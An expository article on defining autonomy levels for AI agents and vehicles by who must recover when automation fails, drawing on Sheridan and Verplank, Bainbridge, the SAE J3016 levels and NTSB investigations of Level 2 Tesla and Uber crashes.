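# Defining autonomy levels for AI agents by who is the fallback when things fail

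## Before 2014: the first levels of automation and the problem of the human supervisor

Levels of automation are scales that describe how a person and a machine share a task. Engineers have made these scales since the 1970s, at first for remote-controlled underwater machines. The best-known one today, from the engineering society SAE International, ranks driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Since 2023, researchers have proposed similar scales for AI agents. A scale can rank systems by how much the machine does without help, or by who the fallback is. The fallback is the person or system that must act to recover, or to reach a safe condition, when the automation fails or leaves the conditions it was built for.

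### AI agents and four questions about a failure

An AI agent is a software system, built on an AI model, that takes actions through tools, such as sending email, changing code or paying invoices. An agent with access to a company's bank account can pay an invoice, whereas a chatbot can only explain how to pay it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses a checklist of six properties to decide whether a system counts as an agent. A system has minimal agency if it has a goal, receives information from its environment and can affect that environment. A fully agentic system also works in repeated cycles, changes its behaviour in response to feedback and has a defined stopping condition. One of the paper's seven types of system is the transaction agent, which carries out financial or commercial actions.

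Suppose a company lets such an agent pay its suppliers overnight. Two suppliers have nearly the same name, and at two in the morning the agent matches an invoice to the wrong one and sends the money. An accountant finds the mistake at nine. Four separate questions arise:

- **Capability:** what can the agent do? In tests it may match almost every invoice correctly.
- **Permission:** what may it do without asking? The company might let it pay any invoice, or only small ones, or only prepare payments for someone to release.
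- **Fallback:** who must stop any further wrong payments and try to get the money back?
- **Legal responsibility:** who answers for the loss? It could be the company, the agent's vendor or the bank, and none of them need be the party that does the recovering.

An answer to one question does not settle the others. For example, the same agent, with the same test results, can have wide permission in one company and none in another. "Fallback" can also mean two things. The assigned fallback is the party that a standard, contract or product manual names, here perhaps the accountant. The effective fallback is the party that in practice notices the failure and can act in time. At two in the morning the accountant is asleep, so the company has only an assigned fallback for seven hours.

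Liu and colleagues score risk on twelve dimensions, with separate marks for autonomy, for action authority (from read-only access to full power to execute transactions) and for whether anyone can undo the agent's actions. The autonomy mark depends on whether a human can intervene, but none of the twelve dimensions covers who is required to intervene.

### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

Liu and colleagues trace their autonomy levels back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a 188-page review of how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. A fully autonomous robot was then out of reach for such work. The two engineers therefore looked at partial arrangements, and in particular at supervisory control, in which a person gives tasks to a machine and then monitors it. Their ten levels mapped the design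 choices in between. The version that most later writers reproduce is a condensed list:

1. The computer offers no help; the human decides and acts.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the human afterwards.
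8. It acts, and informs the human only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the human only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the human.

Levels 2 to 4 describe who produces the options, Levels 5 and 6 describe who lets the action go ahead, and Levels 7 to 9 describe whether the human is told about it. In the invoice case, the agent is at Level 5 if an accountant must approve each payment. It is at Level 6 if payments go out after an hour unless she cancels them, and at Level 7 if she only receives a receipt. The scale mostly ranks how much the agent is permitted to do on its own. A wrong payment can happen at any level from 5 upwards, and the list does not specify who must then recover the money.

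The original table ran to three pages and contained more detail than the list. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) describes its separate columns for what the human does and what the computer does, with arrows between them. The table's title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", a restriction that later users dropped when they applied the levels to whole systems. The paper also identifies a gap that matters for the fallback, which is that the table has no stop function, even though one description has the computer inform the human in plenty of time to stop it. Readers must also infer the human's duty to monitor from the fact that only the human can request options and only the computer can report back.

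Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected. In 2000 he published a revision with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, which grades four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An invoice agent might read and match invoices without help, recommend a payment, and still wait for a person to release it. A single number would not show these differences. The four grades show where the human remains involved, but they still describe the task in normal operation.

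Johnson and colleagues object that the four functions leave out how the human and the machine depend on each other. Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) rejects the assumption that more automation must mean less human control, and proposes measuring the two on separate axes. Some researchers also doubt whether the models predict how people behave. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a fellow human-factors researcher, agree that models based on human information processing may not describe operators in complex systems.

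### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about what happens to the person who has to step in when the automation stops working. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck.

She argues that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of jobs and often little support for doing them. The operator's two general duties are to monitor whether the automatic system is working and to take over, or call someone more experienced, when it is not.

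Taking over from automation requires manual skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. This skill fades without use, so a former expert who has been monitoring the plant may control it like a beginner. When the operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong with the process, so it needs unusual actions and the operator ought to be more skilled and less busy than average.

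Knowledge also fades without use. People most easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reports a worry that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Operators also need to know the current state of the plant. In manual plants, they might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over at once has no time to do this and must act on very little information.

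Even monitoring is difficult. Bainbridge cites Norman Mackworth's vigilance studies, published in 1950, which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm is therefore needed to detect problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

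A deeper difficulty is that the operator cannot check in real time whether the computer is following its rules correctly, because the company installed it to decide faster than a person and take more into account. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is a poor standard for checking the computer's decisions. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". Better automation makes the problem worse. The most successful systems rarely need the operator to step in, so they give the operator the least practice and may need the most spending on training.

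The paper is only a few pages long and reports no new experiment. The half-hour limit and the account of manual skill are based on other people's studies, and the paper gives no data for the worry about later generations. Part of the argument concerns physical control, which has little counterpart in checking an agent's payments, but the points about attention and current knowledge do not depend on it. An accountant who has looked through several hundred correct payments is in much the same position as the operator watching a panel where little happens.

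Bainbridge did not conclude that humans should never be the fallback. Her remedies depend on how fast a failure develops and what it costs to stop:

- Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down.
- Where the process can wait several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, a manual shutdown is usable.
- Where a failure unfolds within seconds, only a reliable automatic response will do, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the cost of failure is unacceptable, they should not build the plant.
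- For failures somewhat slower than that, heavily rehearsed manual responses can buy time, provided the operator practises often on a realistic simulator.

She adds that automated systems should fail obviously, because an automatic controller that compensates for a developing fault can hide it until it is beyond control. Training has limits too, because nobody can simulate a fault that no one has thought of. She also finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. By her reasoning, the accountant can be a real fallback for the overnight agent only if the bank can still recall the payment at nine. Otherwise, some automatic check has to act before the money leaves.

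### The German and American driving scales

In an ordinary car, the driver is the implicit fallback. Mohan (2018) points out in *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* that carmakers usually rely on the driver to handle failures they did not anticipate, and that automated driving takes this fallback away. The first official driving scales had to specify how much of the fallback role the driver would keep.

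Germany's levels came from a project group at the Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt), which needed definitions before it could study how German law would treat automated cars. *Legal consequences of an increase in vehicle automation*, by Gasser, Arzt and colleagues, first published in 2012, distinguishes five degrees: driver only, assisted, partial automation, high automation and full automation. In an assisted car, the system either steers or controls speed. From partial automation upwards, it does both, and the degrees differ in what they leave to the driver.

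Under partial automation on the German scale, the driver must monitor the system permanently and be ready to take over at any time. High and full automation both lift the duty of permanent monitoring, because the system recognises its own limits and prompts the driver with sufficient lead time. If the driver does not respond, a fully automated car can bring itself to a minimal risk condition, in practice a standstill, from every situation, but a highly automated car cannot always do so. The example systems for high and full automation, a "motorway chauffeur" and a "motorway pilot", do the same driving on the same roads, so the difference between the two levels is in the fallback. High automation has no effective fallback when the driver fails to respond and the car cannot reach safety by itself.

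Gasser and colleagues call a standstill only relatively safe, because much depends on where the car stops, and they note that a slow car stops sooner. They treat legal responsibility as a separate matter and discuss the driver, the vehicle's keeper, the insurer and the manufacturer individually.

The American scale followed in May 2013, in the *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles* from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The scale runs from 0 (no automation) through 1 (separate functions such as cruise control) to 4 (full self-driving for an entire trip). For the levels at which the system both steers and controls speed, the two scales compare as follows.

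| Degree or level | Must the driver keep watch? | Notice before a handover | If the driver does not take over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German, partial | Yes, permanently | None guaranteed | Not specified |
| German, high | Not permanently | Sufficient lead time | The car cannot always reach a minimal risk condition |
| German, full | No | Sufficient lead time | The car reaches a minimal risk condition |
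| US, Level 2 | Yes | None guaranteed | Not specified |
| US, Level 3 | Not constantly | "Sufficiently comfortable transition time" | Not specified |
| US, Level 4 | No | No handover expected | Safe operation rests on the system alone |

The US Level 2 driver has the job that Bainbridge thought people could not do. The system handles steering and speed, the driver's hands and feet may be idle, and the system can give up control with no warning. Level 3 requires less attention, but unlike the German scale, its definition makes no provision for a driver who never responds. NHTSA's example of Level 3 was the Google car of the time. Neither scale specifies how many seconds of notice a driver should get.

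NHTSA had no evidence yet that drivers could meet these duties. It planned to study how drivers perform over long periods of automation, what risks come from interrupting their other activities at Level 3, and which ways of handing back control work best after a fault. It hoped to finish the first phase within two years. In the meantime, it advised states to allow self-driving vehicles on public roads only for testing, with a specially licensed driver in the driver's seat who had trained on the system or had enough hours of experience with it.

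## 2014 to 2021: how the SAE driving levels assign the fallback

SAE International issued a scale of driving automation in January 2014, eight months after NHTSA's. An SAE task force reviewed the German levels, discussed them with the institute that wrote them, and kept most of the scheme. It added a sixth level for a car that can drive anywhere, renamed some of the others to make room, and defined the supporting terms. The new names can mislead readers comparing the two scales, because German "high automation" corresponds to SAE Level 3 and German "full automation" to SAE Level 4.

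Engineers know the document by its number, J3016. SAE revised it in 2016, 2018 and 2021, the last time together with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The 2021 edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, has 41 pages, almost half of them definitions. Readers need five of the defined terms to understand the levels.

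### The terms

The *dynamic driving task* is the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic. It consists of steering, controlling speed, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals. It excludes deciding where to go and when to leave. SAE calls the watching and responding "object and event detection and response". A car can keep its lane and following distance while a person still has to do this part.

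The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions a feature is designed for, such as road type, weather, time of day and speed. One of SAE's examples is a driverless vehicle that works only on one military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. The limits of a domain can be imprecise. A motorway feature that needs visible lane markings may be able to handle a short faded stretch by following the car ahead or using a digital map, but if the markings stay faint for longer, it has to ask a person to take over. Level 3 and Level 4 systems must monitor whether they are within their domain and must not operate outside it, while Level 1 and Level 2 systems don't have to, so the driver has to know when the feature stops being reliable.

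In SAE's usage, the *fallback* is the response required when a failure stops the system from reliably doing its share of the driving task or when the car leaves the operational design domain. The party that has to make this response is the assigned fallback. A person can respond by driving on manually or by stopping the car, but an automated system responds only by stopping it. A system may be able to drive without being able to perform the fallback.

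SAE's definition of a failure excludes momentary lapses caused by the design limits of a Level 1 or Level 2 feature. If such a feature misses a stopped lorry, it may be working as designed, and catching the mistake is part of the driver's ordinary job.

The *minimal risk condition* is a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Depending on the fault and the surroundings, the car might stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder or return to its depot. SAE International added the words "stable, stopped" in 2021. The 2018 edition of the same document had only "a condition".

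The *fallback-ready user* exists only at Level 3. This person must be qualified and able to drive. They need not watch the road, but they must be receptive to the system's requests to intervene and to evident faults in the vehicle. SAE uses a fire alarm to explain how being receptive differs from monitoring, since people can hear an alarm and act on it without having watched it. If a front tyre bursts, the user should feel the car pull to one side and take over, whether or not the system has issued a request. SAE does not expect the user to notice if the glass falls out of a door mirror, because the loss is not apparent and does not affect the system's driving. The role removes the long monitoring that Bainbridge thought people could not sustain, but not the problem of taking over suddenly.

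### The six levels

SAE sorts features by five criteria: whether the system steers or controls speed, whether it does both at once, whether it also watches the road and responds, whether it also performs the fallback, and whether its domain is limited. This table is SAE International's summary, with simpler column headings.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed? | Who watches the road and responds? | Who is the fallback? | Is the domain limited? |
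| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| 2, partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| 3, conditional driving automation | System | System | Fallback-ready user | Yes |
| 4, high driving automation | System | System | System | Yes |
| 5, full driving automation | System | System | System | No |

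The fallback column has three values: the driver at Levels 0 to 2, the fallback-ready user at Level 3, and the system at Levels 4 and 5. The 2018 table has the same three. A scale based on the fallback alone would therefore have three levels instead of six.

Only the boundary between Levels 3 and 4 depends on the fallback alone. Levels 0, 1 and 2 differ in how much of the steering and speed control the system does. Levels 2 and 3 differ in who watches the road. Level 5 has the same fallback as Level 4 but no limit on the domain.

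The driver at Level 2 and the fallback-ready user at Level 3 are usually the same person in the same seat, so the three values in the fallback column do not stand for three separate parties. The two levels differ in whether that person has been watching the road. The column therefore combines who must act with how prepared they are. Without preparedness, it would have only two values, human and system. Preparedness is worth including because someone who has been watching the road needs much less warning than someone who has been reading. SAE's definitions reflect this difference, since a Level 2 driver is not guaranteed any warning, while a Level 3 system must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after it asks for help.

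Unlike the other columns, the domain column describes the conditions in which a system performs its role. SAE acknowledges that these conditions are independent of the role, and that it merged the two into one scale for simplicity. As a result, a higher level does not always mean a more capable system. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, because nothing else can get on to the track. A Level 3 car that drives on open roads in mixed traffic and bad weather has a much harder task. SAE therefore treats the numbers as category names, not as a ranking of merit or sophistication, and asks anyone who describes a feature to give both its level and its domain.

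Levels also apply to individual features rather than whole cars. One car might have Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 highway assistant, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking, and its level at any moment is that of the feature in use. On a single trip, its owner could drive to the highway, become the fallback-ready user in a traffic jam, drive again after the exit, and then get out while the car parks itself with no human fallback.

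### One crash scene at three levels

In SAE's example of fallback at Level 3, a crash has left a wreck across the lanes of a freeway. A feature that drives the car in traffic jams reaches the crash scene, cannot handle it, and issues a request to intervene. The fallback-ready user takes over and steers around the wreck. The car does not need to reach a minimal risk condition, because the trip can continue.

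The definitions imply a different sequence at Level 2, where the system might slow down or might not detect the wreck, and it need not alert anyone. The driver should already have seen the wreck and be braking.

At Level 4, nobody in the car has to do anything. If the system cannot get past the wreck, it must bring the car to a minimal risk condition. It may prompt the person in the driver's seat to take over, but it cannot rely on a response, because that person is a passenger and may be asleep. SAE's 2018 edition allowed a Level 4 system to issue a "request to intervene", but the 2021 edition reserves that term for Level 3, where somebody has a duty to respond.

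Level 4 guarantees a safe stop without human help, but people may still have to finish the trip. In one of SAE's examples, a driverless vehicle that serves a fixed area of a city centre develops a failure that affects its driving. It turns on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks and calls for help. That completes the fallback, although someone still has to deal with the vehicle at the roadside. In another example, a delivery vehicle on a closed campus parks itself after a failure, and a remote driver then takes it back to its yard.

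Remote operators made the boundary between Level 3 and Level 4 difficult to draw. In SAE International's interview *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, describes the subject as one of the hardest in the revision. Her example is a driverless vehicle stuck behind a double-parked one, which it can pass only by crossing into the oncoming lane. The vehicle signals a person in an operations centre. It is Level 3 if that person steers it past with a joystick, and Level 4 if the person sends instructions and the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre itself.

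Her rule is stricter than some of the document's own examples. The campus vehicle remains Level 4 even though a remote driver brings it home. The difference is that the campus vehicle had already reached safety by itself. The 2021 edition also allows the fallback-ready user of a Level 3 vehicle to be away from the vehicle if they can notice both the system's requests and evident faults in the vehicle. The committee had debated that change for the 2018 edition and postponed it.

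### A level records what the maker intended

A carmaker assigns the level of its own feature. SAE International says nobody can specify a complete set of tests that would conclusively establish a feature's level. The level instead reflects the maker's design intent and its instructions to users. The fallback column therefore shows the assigned fallback, but not whether an effective one exists. SAE states that a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep in the driver's seat is still the fallback-ready user.

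A system's level depends on what it is designed to do. A Level 5 feature does not automatically become Level 4 because there is one road it cannot drive. A Level 4 prototype with a test driver at the wheel is still Level 4, because the finished product is not supposed to need one.

Tests cannot prove that a feature is Level 4, because the claim covers every failure that can occur within the domain, and no finite number of test drives can cover them all. Repeated failures can still cast doubt on the claim, but SAE does not say when they should change the level. It does accept that a feature is Level 3, not Level 4, if it occasionally relies on a remote person to perform the fallback. The level seems to drop if the maker has put a human in place to catch failures, but not if the feature fails in a way the maker did not plan for. An outsider watching a car on the road may be unable to tell which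 applies.

Because the level depends on design intent, a maker can also classify a feature below its actual capability. SAE's table lists minimum capabilities, so a company could build a car that handles nearly everything in its domain, classify the feature as Level 2 and keep the driver as the fallback. Wendling expects the check on a company that promises Level 3 but delivers Level 2 to come from outside the document, through legal liability and complaints from competitors.

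SAE calls its levels "descriptive and informative, rather than normative, and technical rather than legal". The document is voluntary and sets no requirements, so a feature is not unsafe or non-compliant just because it falls short of the Level 4 definition. SAE warns that words such as "driver" and "operator" may have different meanings in law, so the fallback column does not determine who is legally responsible. However, one of the document's stated purposes is to help lawmakers decide which vehicles a rule covers, and Wendling notes that Germany had already written conditions on the Level 3 handover into law.

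### Why there is no "Level 2-plus"

By 2021, suppliers were advertising features as "Level 2-plus", meaning more than ordinary Level 2 but less than Level 3. Wendling rejects the term: "There are no in-betweens!" The person in the driver's seat either has to watch the road or doesn't. A car that performs the whole driving task except when it makes a mistake is Level 2, because someone has to watch for the mistakes. SAE's text also excludes fractional levels such as 2.5, because they would blur the division of roles between the person and the system. A Level 3 feature that can reach safety by itself in most but not all conditions is still Level 3, not a "partial" Level 4.

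The interviewers asked whether a driver using Super Cruise was the fallback-ready user. They considered this hands-free system from General Motors the most sophisticated on sale. Wendling answered that Super Cruise is Level 2 because it does not guarantee a warning when something goes wrong. If an object falls off the truck ahead, the driver must be ready to respond without notice. For that reason, a camera points at the driver's face, and the system turns off if the driver stops paying attention.

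Her position is hard to fault as a way of assigning duties, since nobody can follow an instruction to watch the road slightly less. But the level number does not indicate how often the driver will have to act. Two Level 2 cars can differ greatly in this, and crashes of Level 2 cars later showed that the difference affects whether a driver stays alert.

### What the levels leave open

A Level 3 user may not respond to a request to take over. In SAE's example, the traffic clears, the traffic-jam feature reaches the limit of its domain, and the user ignores the request. The vehicle may then use what SAE calls a failure mitigation strategy, which stops it in its lane and turns on the hazard lights. SAE first defined this term in 2021 and treats it as a function of the vehicle, separate from the automated driving system and outside the scope of the levels. A car can be Level 3 without this function.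 If the user of such a car doesn't respond, the assigned fallback has failed and nothing replaces it, a gap that NHTSA's Level 3 also had. Level 4 has a much rarer version of this problem. If both the main and the backup power fail, the system can no longer steer the car to safety, and only the optional stop remains.

SAE does not specify how much warning a Level 3 user should get either. The request must come in "sufficient time", and the only figure is the "several seconds" for which the system keeps driving. Wendling goes further in the interview, arguing that the car must deal with every safety- and time-critical situation itself before it hands over. For events on the road, her rule is consistent with the document, which counts the response to them as part of the system's normal operation. The burst tyre is harder to reconcile with her rule, because the user has to respond to the car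 pulling to one side, possibly without a request or several more seconds of automated driving.

Some failures have no human assigned to notice them. A Level 3 user must respond to requests to take over and to evident faults, while the system monitors its own driving. If the system misreads the road and doesn't detect the error, it issues no request, and if the car also feels normal, the user has no reason to look up. The overnight invoice agent's mistake was this kind of failure, because nothing raised an alarm.

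The levels also don't require any check that the user is awake. SAE considers it useful to monitor the user at Levels 2 and 3, but leaves guidance on how to do so to its other documents.

The 2021 text is still the current edition, but a revision is under way. ISO still publishes the first edition of its equivalent, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which the British Standards Institution listed in September 2026 as current but under review. Work on its replacement began on 8 August 2023, according to the project's entry at DIN, the German standards institute.

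## 2016 to 2026: why drivers failed as the fallback in Level 2 cars

At Level 2, the driver has to catch whatever the system misses, often without warning. From 2016 on, several people in the United States died in crashes where a Level 2 system missed a large obstacle and the driver did nothing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such crashes, used data from the cars to reconstruct what the system and driver did beforehand. It looks for causes and does not assign blame or legal liability.

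### Williston, 2016

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph on a divided highway near Williston, Florida, when an oncoming truck turned left across its path. The car passed under the trailer, which tore off the car's roof and killed the driver. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, which combines adaptive cruise control with automatic steering within the lane. NTSB investigators obtained the car's records from Tesla, including when the driver had his hands on the wheel (*Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, 2017).

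Autopilot never detected the truck. Tesla had designed the car's emergency braking to recognise a vehicle ahead in the same lane, but not one crossing the road, so the car did not brake or sound a warning. The driver did not brake or steer either. His last input came 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash, when he set the cruising speed to 74 mph, 9 mph above the limit.

The weather was clear and the road was straight. NTSB calculated from the sight distance of 1,132 feet that the two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds. The Tesla driver had less time than that to see the danger because, according to a witness, his car came over a rise before the truck began to turn. NTSB still concluded that either driver had time to prevent the crash. It found no sign that the Tesla driver was tired or impaired by alcohol or drugs, and could not establish why he was inattentive.

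He had probably stopped supervising long before. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds of that time. At speeds above 45 mph, the software waited one to five minutes before it displayed a reminder to hold the wheel, then sounded a chime if the driver ignored it. This driver received seven reminders and six chimes, and each time a brief touch was enough to satisfy Tesla's check and restart the sequence.

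He was also using Autopilot on a road that Tesla's manual excluded. The manual restricted automatic steering to highways with entry and exit ramps, but this highway had ordinary side roads, and the truck was turning into one of them. Tesla's software used map data to classify roads and to cap the car's speed on some of them, but it did not switch Autopilot off on roads that the manual excluded. SAE leaves it to a Level 2 driver to know where the system stops being reliable, whereas NTSB recommended that carmakers design cars to enforce that limit.

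The NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It said Autopilot's design contributed to the overreliance by letting him disengage from driving for so long.

NHTSA, the safety regulator, had investigated 43,781 Teslas after the crash and closed the case in January 2017 without finding a defect. Its track tests confirmed that the Teslas' emergency braking handled crossing vehicles poorly, but so did a comparable Mercedes's, and none of the carmakers it asked had designed their systems for them. The two agencies' findings are compatible because, in SAE's terms, the system had not failed. The truck was beyond its design limits, and responding to it was the driver's job. A regulator that asks only whether such a system performed as designed will find no defect, even if people are poorly suited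 to the driver's job.

### Mountain View, 2018

Walter Huang, a 38-year-old engineer at Apple, died on 23 March 2018 on a motorway in Mountain View, California. At the point where a left-hand exit lane splits off, a paved triangle opens between the lanes and ends at a concrete barrier. Autopilot steered his Tesla Model X into the triangle. The Truth About Cars' *NTSB Report Says Tesla Was Accelerating* (2018) reproduced the timeline from the preliminary report:

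| Time before impact | Event |
| --- | --- |
| More than 15 minutes | The car gives two visual alerts and one audible alert to hold the wheel |
| Last 60 seconds | The car detects Huang's hands three times, for 34 seconds in total |
| 8 seconds | The car is following another vehicle at about 65 mph |
| 7 seconds | The car begins to steer left |
| Last 6 seconds | The car detects no hands on the wheel |
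| 4 seconds | The car is no longer following another vehicle |
| Last 3 seconds | The car speeds up from 62 to 70.8 mph, and nobody brakes or steers away |

With no vehicle ahead, the cruise control was apparently returning to the 75 mph that Huang had set. He had at most seven seconds to notice that the steering was wrong, and the car gave him no alert. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Tesla Autopilot System Warned Driver to Put Hands on Wheel* quotes an engineer, Dr. Humphreys, who was struck that "the car was silent" as it drove into the barrier.

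Huang had his hands on the wheel for more than half of the last minute, so by the car's measure he was far more engaged than the Williston driver, but he was probably not watching the road. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* gives the probable cause as Autopilot steering into the triangle because of its limitations, and Huang failing to respond because he was distracted, likely by a game on his phone, and relied too much on Autopilot. NTSB again listed ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor.

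Huang had reported that Autopilot steered towards a triangle of this kind on earlier trips, and the car's data confirmed that he had corrected it, according to Insurance Journal's *Safety Probe Finds Tesla Driver Killed in Crash Reported Prior Autopilot Problems* (2020). He was an effective fallback on those trips, which makes his inattention on the last one harder to excuse. But the case also shows how demanding the role is, because a driver who repeatedly meets the same fault can crash if he misses it once.

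### Tempe, 2018: a paid test driver

Five days before Huang's crash, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was developing a car that would drive itself, and it paid a safety driver to sit in the prototype and catch its mistakes. That job was different from a Tesla driver's, although writers often list the crashes together. Under SAE's rules, a Level 4 prototype with a test driver is still Level 4, so during testing the real fallback can be a person who isn't part of the level's definition.

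The car's sensors detected the pedestrian, but Uber had not programmed the car to brake for obstructions, according to Fortune's (2018) report on the NTSB's early findings. The safety driver was therefore responsible for stopping for her.

Test driving has since started to become a qualified occupation. SAE International's *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026), issued in July, sets out an examination for people who supervise automated test vehicles. Drivers can use the certificate to prove their skills, and test facilities can use it in hiring. No such examination exists for owners of Level 2 cars, who also have to supervise an imperfect system on public roads. However, the examination tests skill, and a skilled driver may still stop watching after hours without incident.

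### The tasks left over for the driver

Canellas and Haga, who have a background in aviation and military automation, argue in *Unsafe At Any Level* (2020) that these crashes were foreseeable. SAE's definition of Level 2 gives the driver "the remainder" of the driving task. They call this leftover allocation, where engineers automate whatever they can and assume that a person will do the rest. The definition assumes that the leftover tasks are complete, coherent and possible to perform, but Canellas and Haga think research contradicts this.

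They compare the driver's position to being on a two-person team where only your teammate has the instructions for the assignment. You know that your teammate may be unable to finish it, that you would then have to take over immediately and without notice, and that any failure will be entirely your fault.

A Level 2 driver also has to decide when to switch the system on and off. This requires knowing the system's limits, many of which are hidden from the driver. The driver has too little to do in normal operation and is suddenly overloaded in an emergency. With long use, drivers tend to accept the system's decisions without looking for contrary evidence, and their skills fade, as Bainbridge had predicted for plant operators.

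A court can hold a designer liable if scientists already knew of a systematic link between a kind of accident and a precaution that the designer did not take. Canellas and Haga conclude that nearly 70 years of research on human supervision meets that test. They also quote a 2018 comment by Sheridan, who had drawn up the original ten levels of automation forty years earlier. Sheridan said he never meant such levels as a prescription for design, and he gave the driving levels that NHTSA had adopted from SAE as an example of levels that don't suit their context.

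SAE's table explicitly assigns both watching the road and the fallback to the Level 2 driver, so the criticism that the driving levels describe only what the automation can do goes too far. The more serious problem is that the table does not require any evidence that drivers can do these jobs. A handful of fatal crashes cannot show whether they can either, because nobody counts the times a driver stepped in and no crash followed.

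### How often drivers catch a silent failure

Most experiments on handovers have studied the easier case, in which the system asks the driver to take over. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reviews the few that studied silent failures, in which the automation misses a hazard and gives no alarm. Louw and colleagues found that after a silent failure of lane-keeping, drivers who were busy with another task responded more slowly and left their lane more often. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues found that drivers braked later after a silent failure than in ordinary manual driving.

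Wang and colleagues put 48 drivers in a moving simulator for a city drive with six silent failures. Some hazards were in plain view, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light, and others were hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked car. The hazard, or a clue to it, was visible for 8 to 15 seconds. Braking or turning the wheel by more than a set amount counted as a takeover.

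The analysis includes 218 of these events. Drivers took over in 186 and did nothing in 32, about one in seven. Those who took over did so an average of only 1.1 seconds before the collision. Drivers did worse at night and when the hazard was hidden at first.

These drivers had advantages that an ordinary owner lacks. They were 28 years old on average, knew driver-assistance systems, and had practised on a silent failure beforehand. They also met six failures in one drive, whereas an owner might meet one after months of uneventful use. Other conditions could have made them miss more failures, since nobody in a simulator risks injury and the researchers chose hazards that were hard to anticipate. The one-in-seven figure is therefore not an estimate of how often drivers miss failures on the road. Still, even prepared drivers who expected trouble missed a substantial share, and many of those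 who succeeded had almost no time to spare.

The study also tested whether a display on the windscreen could help. Some drivers saw boxes around objects the system had detected, some saw its planned path, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. The boxes made drivers more aware of the situation, and more aware drivers took over more often. Showing the planned path increased drivers' trust in the system, with or without the boxes. No display had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over, although the analysis suggests an indirect benefit through awareness. With 12 drivers per display, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

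### Trying to keep the driver's attention

After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked carmakers to find a better way to detect whether a driver is engaged, since someone can touch the wheel without looking at the road. By then, Tesla had shortened the time drivers could keep their hands off the wheel before a reminder. Above 45 mph, the first reminder now came after two or three minutes, and a driver who triggered three alerts lost automatic steering for an hour or until the next restart. A United Nations rule for Europe, due to take effect in 2018, was much stricter. It required a warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and a controlled switch-off after a minute.

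Fortune (2019) reported that Tesla had still not responded to NTSB's recommendation two years later. The article was about another Autopilot crash, in which the car had detected no hands on the wheel for the last 3 minutes and 41 seconds.

NHTSA opened a larger investigation of Autopilot in 2021. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States and sent them software with more prominent alerts and stronger attention checks. NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, but crashes had continued after the update, so it immediately opened another into whether the fix was adequate. NHTSA is separately investigating how Tesla's systems perform in poor visibility. In July 2026, Electrek, a trade site often critical of Tesla, reported that the agency had upgraded that investigation to an engineering analysis of 3.2 million vehicles, the last stage before it can seek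 a recall.

Other carmakers also had weak safeguards. In March 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published its first ratings of how well partial automation systems keep drivers involved. It tested 14 systems and rated 11 poor, two marginal, one acceptable and none good.

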